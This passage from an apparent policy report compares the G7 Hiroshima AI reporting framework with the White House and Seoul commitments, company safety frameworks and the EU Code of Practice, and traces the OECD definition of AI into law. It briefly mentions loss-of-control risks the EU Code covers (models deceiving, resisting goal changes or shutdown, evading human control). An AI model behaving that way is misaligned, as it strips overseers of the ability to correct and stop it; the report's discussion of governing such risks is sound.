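| Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence over future rules |
| Business customers and technical partners | Clearer contracts and clearer responsibility for risks |
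| The general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs | Trust and a better brand |
| Their own employees | Shared awareness of how the company governs AI |

The reports are uneven in large part because companies write for different audiences. A company writing for engineers at a client firm will describe its testing procedures, while one writing for students will explain its values in plain language. The list of audiences does not separately include specialists who test models for dangerous capabilities, although they are the readers most likely to notice a weak safety claim.

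NEC has been open about hoping to influence regulation. At a public event in November 2025, NEC's Miho Naganuma said the company joined partly because it expected the framework to line up with future Japanese policy, and NEC wanted industry's views in the design from the start (summarised in Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, 2026).

### The benefit inside the company

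Interviewees most often cited an internal benefit. To fill in the form, a company's research, security, legal and ethics departments have to agree on what the company does, and several companies had apparently never written this down in one place. Ema and colleagues do not count answers, but they attribute this benefit to "many" interviewees and most other benefits to "some" or "a number".

At the November event, the moderator asked three of the eight companies about benefits, and all three also mentioned an internal one. Rakuten's speaker said that teams working separately on AI had gained a common picture of the company's practices. Naohiro Furukawa, who had been solely responsible for AI governance at the start-up ABEJA since 2020, said that some questions made him notice things he had overlooked, but he did not say what they were. The setting was friendly, since the organisers wanted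 to recruit more companies and Furukawa had joined after Ema invited him.

Koichi Takagi, who coordinated the report for the telecoms company KDDI, replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name and had tools such as ChatGPT write the first drafts. Takagi said this worked well because the task is mostly to rearrange information that is already public. KDDI's staff then checked and adjusted the drafts in internal consultations, so the process still involved some coordination. But his account suggests that a company can produce most of a report without asking its model testers for new information.

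Better coordination would matter for frontier safety if it settled, for example, who can stop a release when a test goes badly. Neither study gives an example of a company that added a test or delayed a model because of the reporting questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues' own survey included a yes/maybe/no question on whether reporting had helped bring about changes to the organisation's policies. Their report does not give the tally, which would have been its most useful number, even from a small and self-selected group.

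### Doubt about how much to disclose

Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed did not understand what some questions were for or how much detail to give. They were unsure whether to describe particular models or company-wide policy, and firms that both build and use AI did not know which role to answer in. Furukawa had trouble with "unreasonable risk", which the OECD did not define.

Some interviewees defended the vague definition of "advanced AI systems" because its breadth let in companies that work with small models or adapt other developers' open-weight ones. That is a fair argument for wide participation, but a broad definition doesn't help a reader who wants to know how OpenAI tests for biological risks.

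Bogen and colleagues partly blame the wording of the questions. Many took the form "does your organisation do X?", which a company could answer just by saying it had a policy. Most companies also didn't distinguish their current practices from those they were planning or piloting, and few gave figures such as error rates. The report therefore recommends follow-up questions, two of which would be valuable for frontier developers: whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure, and who decides when a risk is high.

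Some of the Tokyo interviewees doubted that a year was the right interval between updates. Bogen and colleagues recommend tying updates to events such as a big jump in capability or a major incident. This would suit frontier AI much better, because a developer can release several models between annual reports.

### Who knows about the framework, and who stayed away

About half of the survey's respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness among people who work on AI is probably lower, since those who clicked on a post about a G7 questionnaire were more likely than most to have heard of the framework. The published question on familiarity allows only "yes" or "no", and Bogen and colleagues do not explain how they distinguished outline knowledge from detailed knowledge. Still, the general finding is believable, because the Tokyo interviewees independently complained that few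 people inside or outside their companies understood the framework.

A more striking finding is that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire reported in the first round. A comparison of the two lists confirms that eight did, if Google and Google DeepMind count separately. But this figure understates the task force's commitment, because its members included SaferAI, the French testing laboratory LNE and the German research institute DFKI, which had less reason to report than a company selling AI. Without those three, and with Google counted once, seven of 13 reported. Meta and Mistral were among those that did not, which matters more than the percentage.

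Neither study explains why particular companies did not take part. Ema and colleagues interviewed only organisations that had reported. Bogen and colleagues sought out non-participants and heard that deciding what to include takes time and that small firms may lack the staff for it. These reasons are a poor explanation for Meta's absence. Bogen and colleagues also point out that the rules exclude companies in 13 countries whose governments belong to the Friends Group, including the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia, and recommend allowing those companies to take part.

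### The dispute over scoring

At the June meeting in Tokyo, Ema and colleagues showed participants a set of evaluation criteria with a sample ranking of companies. Some participants objected strongly, and the researchers came to agree with them. They argue in their paper that simple scores would make companies less willing to report, and that a fair judgement has to allow for differences between industries and cultures. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it was meant to capture. If a ranking gave points for red teaming, for instance, a company could earn them with a superficial exercise that finds nothing.

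The objection was sometimes qualified. In their slides for an OECD workshop that month, Ema and colleagues recorded a preference for keeping the framework "voluntary and non-evaluative". The July slides report that many companies opposed ranking "without considering business model differences", which leaves open whether they would accept a ranking that did consider them. The researchers also accept that somebody should check the reports for honesty, and would leave this to regulators and courts, which can act against deceptive claims, and to journalists, academics and civil society.

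Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), who work at Canadian policy institutes, take the opposite view in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*. They complain that any organisation that completes the form gets the same recognition under the HAIP brand, whether its practices are good or poor, and even if the information it submits is wrong. They propose that a council drawn from several sectors review the reports and publish recommendations, and they want governments to make reporting compulsory, either by law or as a condition of contracts and funding. Bogen and colleagues argue that a company with unusually good practices gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot see that it is better than its rivals. They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps.

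The fear that grading companies would deter them from reporting rests on what companies told researchers, and companies have an obvious interest in not being graded. Their behaviour since then supports it only weakly. More organisations reported to the OECD under version 2.0, even though its answers are easier to compare. This is at best a partial test, because the OECD also simplified the form and worked hard to recruit participants, and comparable answers are not a ranking. The Future of Life Institute already grades frontier developers, and Meta and xAI, which got low grades, have never reported to the OECD. Their absence could reflect either deterrence or indifference.

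The worry that scoring would discourage candour is more serious. A developer that describes a near miss could lose marks for it, while one that promises to disclose incidents "when appropriate" would not, so a crude ranking would reward vagueness. But companies wrote vague answers in 2025 without any official ranking, so leaving reports unscored does not produce candour either. A sensible scheme could give credit for disclosing incidents and evidence, even when they are unflattering.

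Good practice can bring some reward without a ranking, so the claim that it earns nothing without comparison is also only partly right. At the November event, Muneki Nemoto of the telecoms group NTT reported more enquiries from institutional investors, at home and abroad, after the company had talked publicly about its work. But this interest seems to have come from NTT's visibility, and a company with worse safety practices and an equally good speaker might have attracted just as much. Da Mota and colleagues probably overrate the HAIP brand as an incentive, because few people have heard of it. A ranking would also be a weak incentive if customers and investors never looked at it.

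On balance, the objections are convincing against a single ranking of all reporting organizations, which would have to rank OpenAI against a South Korean school. They are much weaker against comparing frontier developers, whose businesses are similar enough for differences between them to be informative. Readers could compare, for example, how long each developer gave outside testers before its latest release, without calculating an overall score.

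The two sides are closer on auditing than they appear. Ema and colleagues would handle outside audits through mechanisms separate from the framework. Bogen and colleagues want companies to state which parts of a report have been independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditor found. This is probably the best proposal in either study, because it would let readers tell audited claims from unaudited ones without anyone having to agree on a grading scheme first. However, companies would still choose their own auditors.

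### Business and civil society

Business groups like the framework largely because it is voluntary and international. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) calls it a promising tool that lets companies describe their practices at their own discretion in a common format. The group, which represents business in OECD discussions, also welcomes the prospect of comparing the measures companies take against risk, so not all of industry shares the Tokyo participants' nervousness about such comparisons.

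The best argument on this side is that a common set of questions can spare companies duplicate work. Paula Goldman, an executive at the software company Salesforce, argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026) that the main regulatory obstacle to responsible AI is fragmentation, because countries define risk and transparency differently. A company that answers one good set of questions can spend the time it saves on safety work. Goldman is defending something her company helped to build, since Salesforce reported in the first round and contributed to version 2.0.

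But there is a saving only if governments accept the report in place of their own paperwork. Ema told the November audience that even in Japan, the framework's keenest supporter, reporting alone does not satisfy the national AI law. Fragmentation is also an argument for common rules, but those could just as well be binding as voluntary.

CAIDP wants enforceable policies, but it called the reports "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability". Its best argument for enforceable policies is legal clarity. A person whose rights an AI system has violated cannot go to court to make the company follow the practices described in a voluntary report, and the company can change those practices a week later. CAIDP also urged G7 countries to ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. Its case is less developed for catastrophic risks. An obligation to terminate systems that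 evade human control sounds right, but someone would have to define evasion and detect it in time.

*Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), which discusses a comparison by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes binding law and public reporting as complementary. A company can reuse the evidence it prepares for EU rules in a G7 report, where customers and rival firms can read it.

The main disagreement is over companies that would rather not report. They face no consequences under the voluntary approach, and their practices may be the ones that most need examining. Bogen and colleagues suggest a compromise that would not need new legislation everywhere. Governments in the Friends Group and large companies that buy AI could count a meaningful report in a supplier's favour when they award contracts. That would give Meta or xAI a commercial reason to report, provided buyers read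 the reports.

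## How the frameworks compare with industry commitments and the EU Code of Practice

By the time the OECD published its first company reports in spring 2025, nearly every large Western developer had made safety commitments to governments, and most have since signed the EU Code of Practice. Companies' answers to the G7 questionnaire therefore often describe things they had already promised elsewhere. The G7 took most of its Code of Conduct from commitments that US companies had made three months earlier. Capability thresholds and conditions for halting development or deployment came from companies' own frontier safety frameworks and a 2024 summit in Seoul. The EU later included them in its Code of Practice, which is overseen by a regulator.

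### What the G7 took from the White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. All eight have a counterpart in the Code of Conduct that G7 leaders issued that October.

| Commitment to the White House, in brief | Action in the Code |
|---|---|
| Red-team models, using staff and outsiders | 1 |
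| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | 2 |
| Publish capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | 3 |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 |
| Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders | 6 |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 7 |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | 8 |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 9 |

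The G7 added Action 5 on governance policies, Action 10 on technical standards and Action 11 on data and intellectual property.

The G7 also borrowed wording from the companies' commitments. The companies had promised to pay attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication and bias. The G7 kept all of these and added nuclear risks, models that train other models, threats to democratic values and chain reactions. It also kept the companies' remark that offensive cyber capabilities can be useful for defence and might belong in a system, which is probably why hacking is the only risk the Code lists with a counterargument. Action 1 also keeps the phrase "Organizations making these commitments", although the Code has no signatories.

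Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI* describes the Code as building on the White House commitments so that they "operate not just in the US but globally".

The G7's wider reach came with less clarity about which models were covered and less accountability for companies. The White House commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. That test would have needed updating, but it was much clearer than the G7's "most advanced". Named companies had also made the White House commitments, so a journalist could ask Meta, for example, whether it had kept them. Inflection listed all 11 actions in the G7 Code and announced its support for each, but the G7 had no procedure for accepting such a promise or following it up.

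### Thresholds and halting at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies reaffirmed the eight White House practices, almost word for word, as "current best practices". They also made several commitments that the G7 had not asked for.

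Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It would explain how it had chosen them and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It would monitor how close its models were to a threshold, and it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. It would publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

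These promises would help with the earlier example of a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes attacks. A developer following the Code tests for the danger and then decides what to do. A developer following the Seoul commitments would have stated beforehand what level of hacking ability it considered intolerable, such as being able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If the model could do this and no safeguard reduced the risk enough, the developer would have to hold it back. Two developers could still choose different thresholds, but outsiders could more easily tell whether each had kept to its own.

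The Seoul commitments are weaker than the Code in two respects. They refer to "severe risks" without naming any, which leaves each company to decide which ones count, and they have no procedure for reporting incidents. The list of dangers is in the Code and the rule for stopping is in the Seoul commitments, so a company that wanted both would have to combine the two texts.

Some Seoul signatories are not eligible for the G7's reporting scheme, including Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

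### Companies' own frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

The idea of thresholds came from the companies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, a month before the G7 leaders issued the Code, so the G7 had an example available but included no thresholds. OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Seven months after the Code, governments at Seoul persuaded 16 companies to adopt the approach.

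A company framework fills in what the Seoul commitments leave open. It usually lists a few dangers, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. For each one, it describes the level of AI capability that would be worrying and the safeguards that must follow. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels and Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" work this way.

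The weakness of these frameworks is that each company writes its own rules, judges whether it has met them, and can change them. The clearest example is Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which turned its binding commitment on when to consider a pause into a recommendation for the whole industry. The Seoul text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly, but this is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold. If a company can drop its stopping rule when competitors press ahead, the rule is least reliable when stopping would hurt its business.

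Companies increasingly have to write their frameworks for more than one audience. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, based an example framework on the EU Code, common features of company policies, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53. The example covers staffing, risk culture, incident response, publication and the events that should trigger a revision. Some of these subjects are closer to Action 5 of the G7 code of conduct than to a list of dangerous capabilities, so company frameworks and the G7 code are becoming more alike.

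The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's body for this work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, days after they made commitments to the White House, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical papers on subjects such as thresholds and testing. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

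This matches Action 4 of the Code fairly well, under which developers should "establish or join mechanisms" for shared safety standards and share information about dangerous capabilities. Engineers at rival companies can warn each other quickly if they don't have to publish the warning. But the public cannot see what members share or whether anybody acts on it, and the Forum is not a regulator. It is also less useful to a government that wants to know about a near miss.

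### What signing the EU Code of Practice entails

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on providers of general-purpose models and extra safety duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission published the EU Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way to show compliance. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the third chapter with a statement from the chapter's chairs, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic risk obligations.

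Signatories to the EU Code must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The G7 framework covers loss of control only indirectly, through self-replication. In the EU Code, loss of control includes deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and people losing the ability to shut a model down.

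For each of these dangers, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It also estimates when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. Otherwise it must take measures such as delaying the release, restricting access or recalling the model, and then repeat the assessment.

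The EU Code adds procedure to the Seoul approach but keeps the main weakness of company frameworks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the risk tiers are set in advance but companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. Signatories must justify their choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, but the Code contains no common limit on risk.

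On other subjects the EU Code supplies much of the detail that is missing from the G7's:

- **Outside testing.** Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. They should get adequate time (at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests) and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can go without them if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and fails to find any.
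- **Security.** The company states which attackers it is defending against. They must include a team equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as insiders. The Code of Conduct also covers insiders, but it does not specify how capable an outside attacker the company should be able to stop.
- **Incidents.** An initial report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI's promise in its 2025 Hiroshima report to share information "when appropriate" had no deadline.
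- **Internal responsibility.** A company can satisfy part of the EU Code by having an executive who does not run research or products monitor its risk management. Bogen and colleagues wanted the OECD to ask about this kind of independence.

The European Commission has also begun to explain what the Code of Practice's terms require. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the rules on internal responsibility, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. The G7 has not issued a comparable guide to what "as appropriate" means in its own framework.

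Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company may redact it only where national security law requires. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith file the full report up to 15 business days late if the company provides an interim report. By contrast, the OECD receives only what the company is willing to publish.

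Signing the EU Code is voluntary and a signatory can withdraw at any time, but a company must obey the AI Act either way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must show compliance by other means, and the Commission expects it to explain how its measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the EU Code. A non-signatory may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the EU Code.

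The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the EU Code's statement that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law. The main difference from a Hiroshima report is the Commission's power to check compliance. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that from 2 August 2026 the Commission could demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls.

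The Commission has started to use the mildest of these powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in response. The OECD's questionnaire would be much more informative if it asked for those numbers, although a company could still decline to answer.

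It is unclear how well the Commission can check the replies. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complain that the most demanding EU obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The chairs of the safety chapter had raised a similar concern in 2025, when they supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

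Incident reporting also has a gap, because the deadlines apply when a model has led to a listed harm, and a near miss does not necessarily trigger them. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's best-known incident of July 2026 was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The OECD's definition of a hazard would cover such near misses, but nobody is required to report them to the OECD.

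### The texts side by side

| | White House (2023) | G7 Code and reporting (2023, 2025) | Seoul (2024) | Company frameworks | EU Code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | Signatories, by their own promise | Nobody | Signatories, by their own promise | The company that wrote it | Signatories, by their own promise; the AI Act binds providers whether or not they sign |
| **Risks named** | Five kinds, including weapons, hacking and self-replication | Seven kinds, from weapons to disinformation | None in particular | Usually weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation |
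| **Capability thresholds** | None | None | Each company sets its own | Each company sets its own | Each company sets measurable tiers |
| **Conditions for halting** | None | Only a general clause against "substantial risks" | Risk stays above the threshold despite safeguards | Vary, and the company can change them | The company finds the risk unacceptable |
| **Outside testing** | Yes | Yes, but "independent" has no definition | Yes, without detail | Varies | Yes, with a definition of independence and some exceptions |
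| **Incident reporting** | General information sharing | Encouraged, with no deadline | No specific procedure | Varies | To the AI Office, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| **Publication** | Reports on major releases | Reports on major releases, plus answers to common questions | A safety framework | The framework itself | Summaries, where necessary to address systemic risk |
| **Consequence of breach** | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Closer scrutiny; under the AI Act, recalls and fines |

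The G7's Code adds little to the other texts' guidance on when a model is too dangerous. But it covers a broader range of issues, including privacy, copyright, disinformation and technical standards as well as weapons and hacking. It is also open to companies that will never train a frontier model, such as a hospital software firm that has no use for a threshold on biological weapons but can describe how it protects patients' data.

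The Hiroshima process also provides a common public format, so anyone can read different companies' answers to the same questions. Seoul signatories publish frameworks in whatever form they like. Under the EU Code, the fullest evidence goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary of a safety report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove sensitive commercial information from that summary.

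Bogen and colleagues describe the Hiroshima questionnaire as giving a "bird's-eye view" of an institution, whereas most documentation schemes cover a particular dataset, model or system. Readers can learn from it who is in charge of risk at a company and how the company's policies fit together. The questionnaire is a poor substitute for the model-by-model evidence that the AI Office receives, but most people will never see that evidence.

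### How much of the questionnaire overlaps with EU rules

In June 2026 CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework with the AI Act and the EU Code. *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the framework's questions concern requirements that the EU rules cover, and that 58% "of these" show strong or partial alignment.

The two percentages have different bases. The 80% is a share of all the questions, while the 58% is a share of that 80%. Multiplying them gives 46%, so a little under half of the questionnaire aligns at least partly with EU rules. Of every 100 questions:

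- about 46 align strongly or partly with an EU requirement
- about 34 concern a subject that the EU rules cover, but without that degree of alignment
- 20 concern something outside the EU rules

The questions most likely to be in the last group are those about research spending and about using AI for health, education or the climate, since the EU does not generally require AI companies to do either. In version 1.0 of the questionnaire, the sections on those subjects contained 8 of the 39 questions, also about a fifth. The OECD has since changed the questionnaire, so the match may be a coincidence.

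The 34 questions probably cover subjects on which the G7 and the EU ask for different things. Incidents are a plausible example. The G7 encourages developers to share information about them with other companies, researchers and the public, while the EU requires a report to a regulator by a deadline. A company that had met the EU's requirement would already have relevant material but would still need to write a new answer.

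Companies can reuse some of their EU evidence, as Ségerie and Salter argue, but this saves less work than the 80% figure suggests. The 46% figure also combines strong and partial alignment, and a partial match might save very little work.

CeSIA measured how much of the questionnaire has an equivalent in EU rules, not how much of the EU rules a Hiroshima report would satisfy. The second share is probably much lower, at least for frontier developers. A company could answer every OECD question without setting a risk tier, giving an outside evaluator 20 business days to test its model, or sending anyone a sample of the model's outputs. The mapping also weights every question equally, so one about AI and climate change counts as much as one about testing for dangerous capabilities.

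Comparing the wording of these texts cannot show how companies behave. A company can accept two texts with identical provisions on red teaming, then test carelessly, or test well and ignore the results. It may also do excellent work on a subject that neither text mentions. Assessing behaviour would require looking at test records, decisions to delay a release, or what happened after an incident.

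### Whether voluntary reporting prepares companies for law

Supporters of the Hiroshima process often present it as useful preparation for regulation. Futurium's *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, a post on a European Commission platform, calls it a "strategic complement" to laws like the AI Act and suggests that companies use one another's reports as a benchmark. It is plausible that the process helps prepare a small company that has never written down who is responsible for AI risk. Some of the Japanese companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed had to work this out to answer the questions, and a regulator would probably ask something similar.

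The evidence is weaker for frontier developers. Ségerie and Salter mainly argue the reverse, that evidence prepared for EU compliance can be used in a Hiroshima report. Mistral signed the EU Code without ever having filed a Hiroshima report, and Cohere signed it before filing its first in 2026. So neither company needed to report to the OECD first, although we can't tell whether doing so would have made compliance easier.

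Companies' own frameworks were probably better preparation for the EU Code than Hiroshima reports were. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or were doing. The final Code requires a framework with risk tiers, which a company that had kept its Seoul commitments would already have in some form. It would still have to add things like deadlines for reporting incidents. A company with only a Hiroshima report might have no thresholds.

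Bogen and colleagues see public reporting as a useful way to show which risks a company prioritises and let others compare approaches, but they write that it alone is "unlikely to suffice" to make companies manage risk thoroughly. A company could also learn from the questionnaire how to describe its practices to a regulator more persuasively, without making them any safer.

### Whether companies choose the easier standard

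The opposite worry is that companies will use voluntary reports to look responsible while avoiding stricter commitments. If so, we would expect some frontier developers to report to the OECD but refuse to sign the EU Code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. The table compares this list with the original Seoul signatories and the Hiroshima reports published by the end of November.

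| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | Pledged |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not eligible |

None of these developers chose the G7's process over the EU's. xAI accepted the EU's stricter safety text but did not answer the G7's easier questionnaire. Meta rejected both, and had announced its refusal to sign the EU Code before the first list of signatories appeared, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). These choices count against the idea that companies use Hiroshima reporting to avoid the EU Code, but there are too few developers to rule it out.

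The tactic would fail in Europe because a Hiroshima report does not release a company from the AI Act. Meta has the same legal duties as a signatory and may face more questions about how it meets them. Signing the safety chapter gives a company like xAI a more predictable relationship with the regulator, and reporting to the OECD offers no comparable benefit.

The worry is more convincing in countries without binding rules for frontier AI. There, a company could present its Hiroshima report as proof of responsible conduct, and a government reluctant to regulate could accept it. The report would not show whether the company applied the same safeguards there as in Europe. A company might give the AI Office a full account of a model's hacking ability but give customers elsewhere only a short statement of its commitment to security.

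Companies can also choose an easier standard without leaving a framework. Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, and EU signatories decide how much risk is acceptable. xAI signed only one of the EU Code's three chapters, although it must still show that it meets the law's requirements on transparency and copyright. Anthropic changed its policy on pausing within its own framework, while it remained a signatory of the EU Code and continued to report to the OECD.

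## Where the frameworks' wording appears in national and regional law

Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, the Council of Europe and California have all used the OECD's definition of an AI system, often almost word for word. Laws that took a safety duty from the OECD Principles or the G7 Code of Conduct are much harder to find. The closest case is a list of dangers in the EU AI Act that repeats most of the Code's list without naming the G7.

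A law probably draws on an OECD or G7 text if the wording matches, the international text came first, and the lawmakers acknowledge their source. Matching wording is stronger evidence when it is distinctive. Any competent drafter might write that companies should manage risks throughout an AI system's lifecycle, but two drafters are unlikely to invent the same odd phrase independently.

Published lists of adopters can be wrong, so the texts themselves need to be compared. *Lineage Entries*, by Custis, Walker and colleagues for Aspen Digital, a US policy programme, traces the origins of legal definitions of AI. It lists the EU AI Act among the texts that used the OECD's 2019 definition, but the Act's final wording is much closer to the 2023 version. It also lists the UK's 2023 white paper on AI, which instead defined AI by its adaptivity and autonomy.

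### The two versions of the definition

The OECD's definition of an "AI system" dates from 2019, and the Council revised it on 8 November 2023.

| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
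| Examples of outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" |
| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD explained each change in a post about the update. An objective can be implicit if nobody programmed it directly. A language model like ChatGPT, for example, acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from training on human feedback. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, although it regards content as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. It replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too, and because "physical" matched the language of "other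 international processes". The OECD (2024) then published an explanatory memorandum in March.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who wrote the entry on the 2023 version for Custis and colleagues, thinks the revision made the definition worse. She finds "implicit objectives" unclear and objects that "infers" suggests a machine that thinks. She also notes that a traditional weather forecasting system would count as AI, since it turns sensor readings into predictions that affect what people do. A law that copies the definition has the same problems, but they matter mainly for simple software. A frontier model is an AI system under either version, so the most widely copied part of the OECD's text makes little difference to frontier safety.

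### The United States copied the 2019 version

Congress used the OECD's 2019 definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research. The first sentence of the version in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022) differs from the main sentence of the OECD's definition only in a comma and the term being defined. Both sentences contain the phrases "human-defined objectives" and "real or virtual environments".

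Congress then added a sentence about how AI systems perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models and use the models to formulate options. That sentence isn't in the Recommendation, but the OECD expert group's 2019 paper on scoping the Principles contains nearly the same description, so the drafters seem to have used the OECD's background work as well as its official text. The definition does not name the OECD, but coincidence is very unlikely because the wording is so close and the paper was published more than a year earlier.

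The 2020 Act borrowed only the definition. It is mostly about research, education and coordination between agencies, and it doesn't require companies to test models or report accidents.

Nathan Walker, who wrote the entry on this Act for Custis and colleagues, counts six executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump that use its definition. He wants Congress to update the definition, which still includes "human-defined objectives" and doesn't mention generating content. Laws that copied the OECD's definition don't change when the OECD revises it. Some later federal texts instead refer to an older definition in a 2018 defence act. *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (Garcia, Tursman and colleagues, 2026) treats that act as the start of a separate family of definitions.

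### The EU and the OECD borrowed from each other

The final definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act closely matches the OECD's wording. The definition, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, includes the OECD's phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives", and gives the same four examples of outputs. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, months after the OECD revised its definition.

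The drafts show a more complicated history, because most of the OECD's 2023 changes had already appeared in an EU text.

| Change in the OECD's 2023 version | Earlier EU text with the same idea |
|---|---|
| "Content" as an output | The Commission's proposal, 2021 |
| "Infers" | The EU Council's position, December 2022 |
| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Parliament's draft, March 2023 |
| "Physical" in place of "real" | Parliament's draft, March 2023 |
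| "Adaptiveness after deployment" | No earlier definition, but Parliament's June 2023 amendments mention systems that "can evolve after deployment" |

The Commission's proposal borrowed from the OECD's 2019 text, including the phrase about human-defined objectives, but covered only software that used techniques on an attached list. The EU Council, which represents member governments, wanted a narrower definition. In its version, described in Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a system "infers" how to achieve objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act* (2023), the governments worried that the definition would cover traditional software, and industry feared that the law would apply to simple calculations in a spreadsheet.

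The European Parliament dropped the list of techniques from the EU AI Act's definition of AI and brought the wording closer to the OECD's. Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* compared Parliament's draft with the OECD's 2019 text, and the main differences were the words "explicit or implicit" and "physical". Parliament adopted this version in June 2023, together with an amendment saying the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations.

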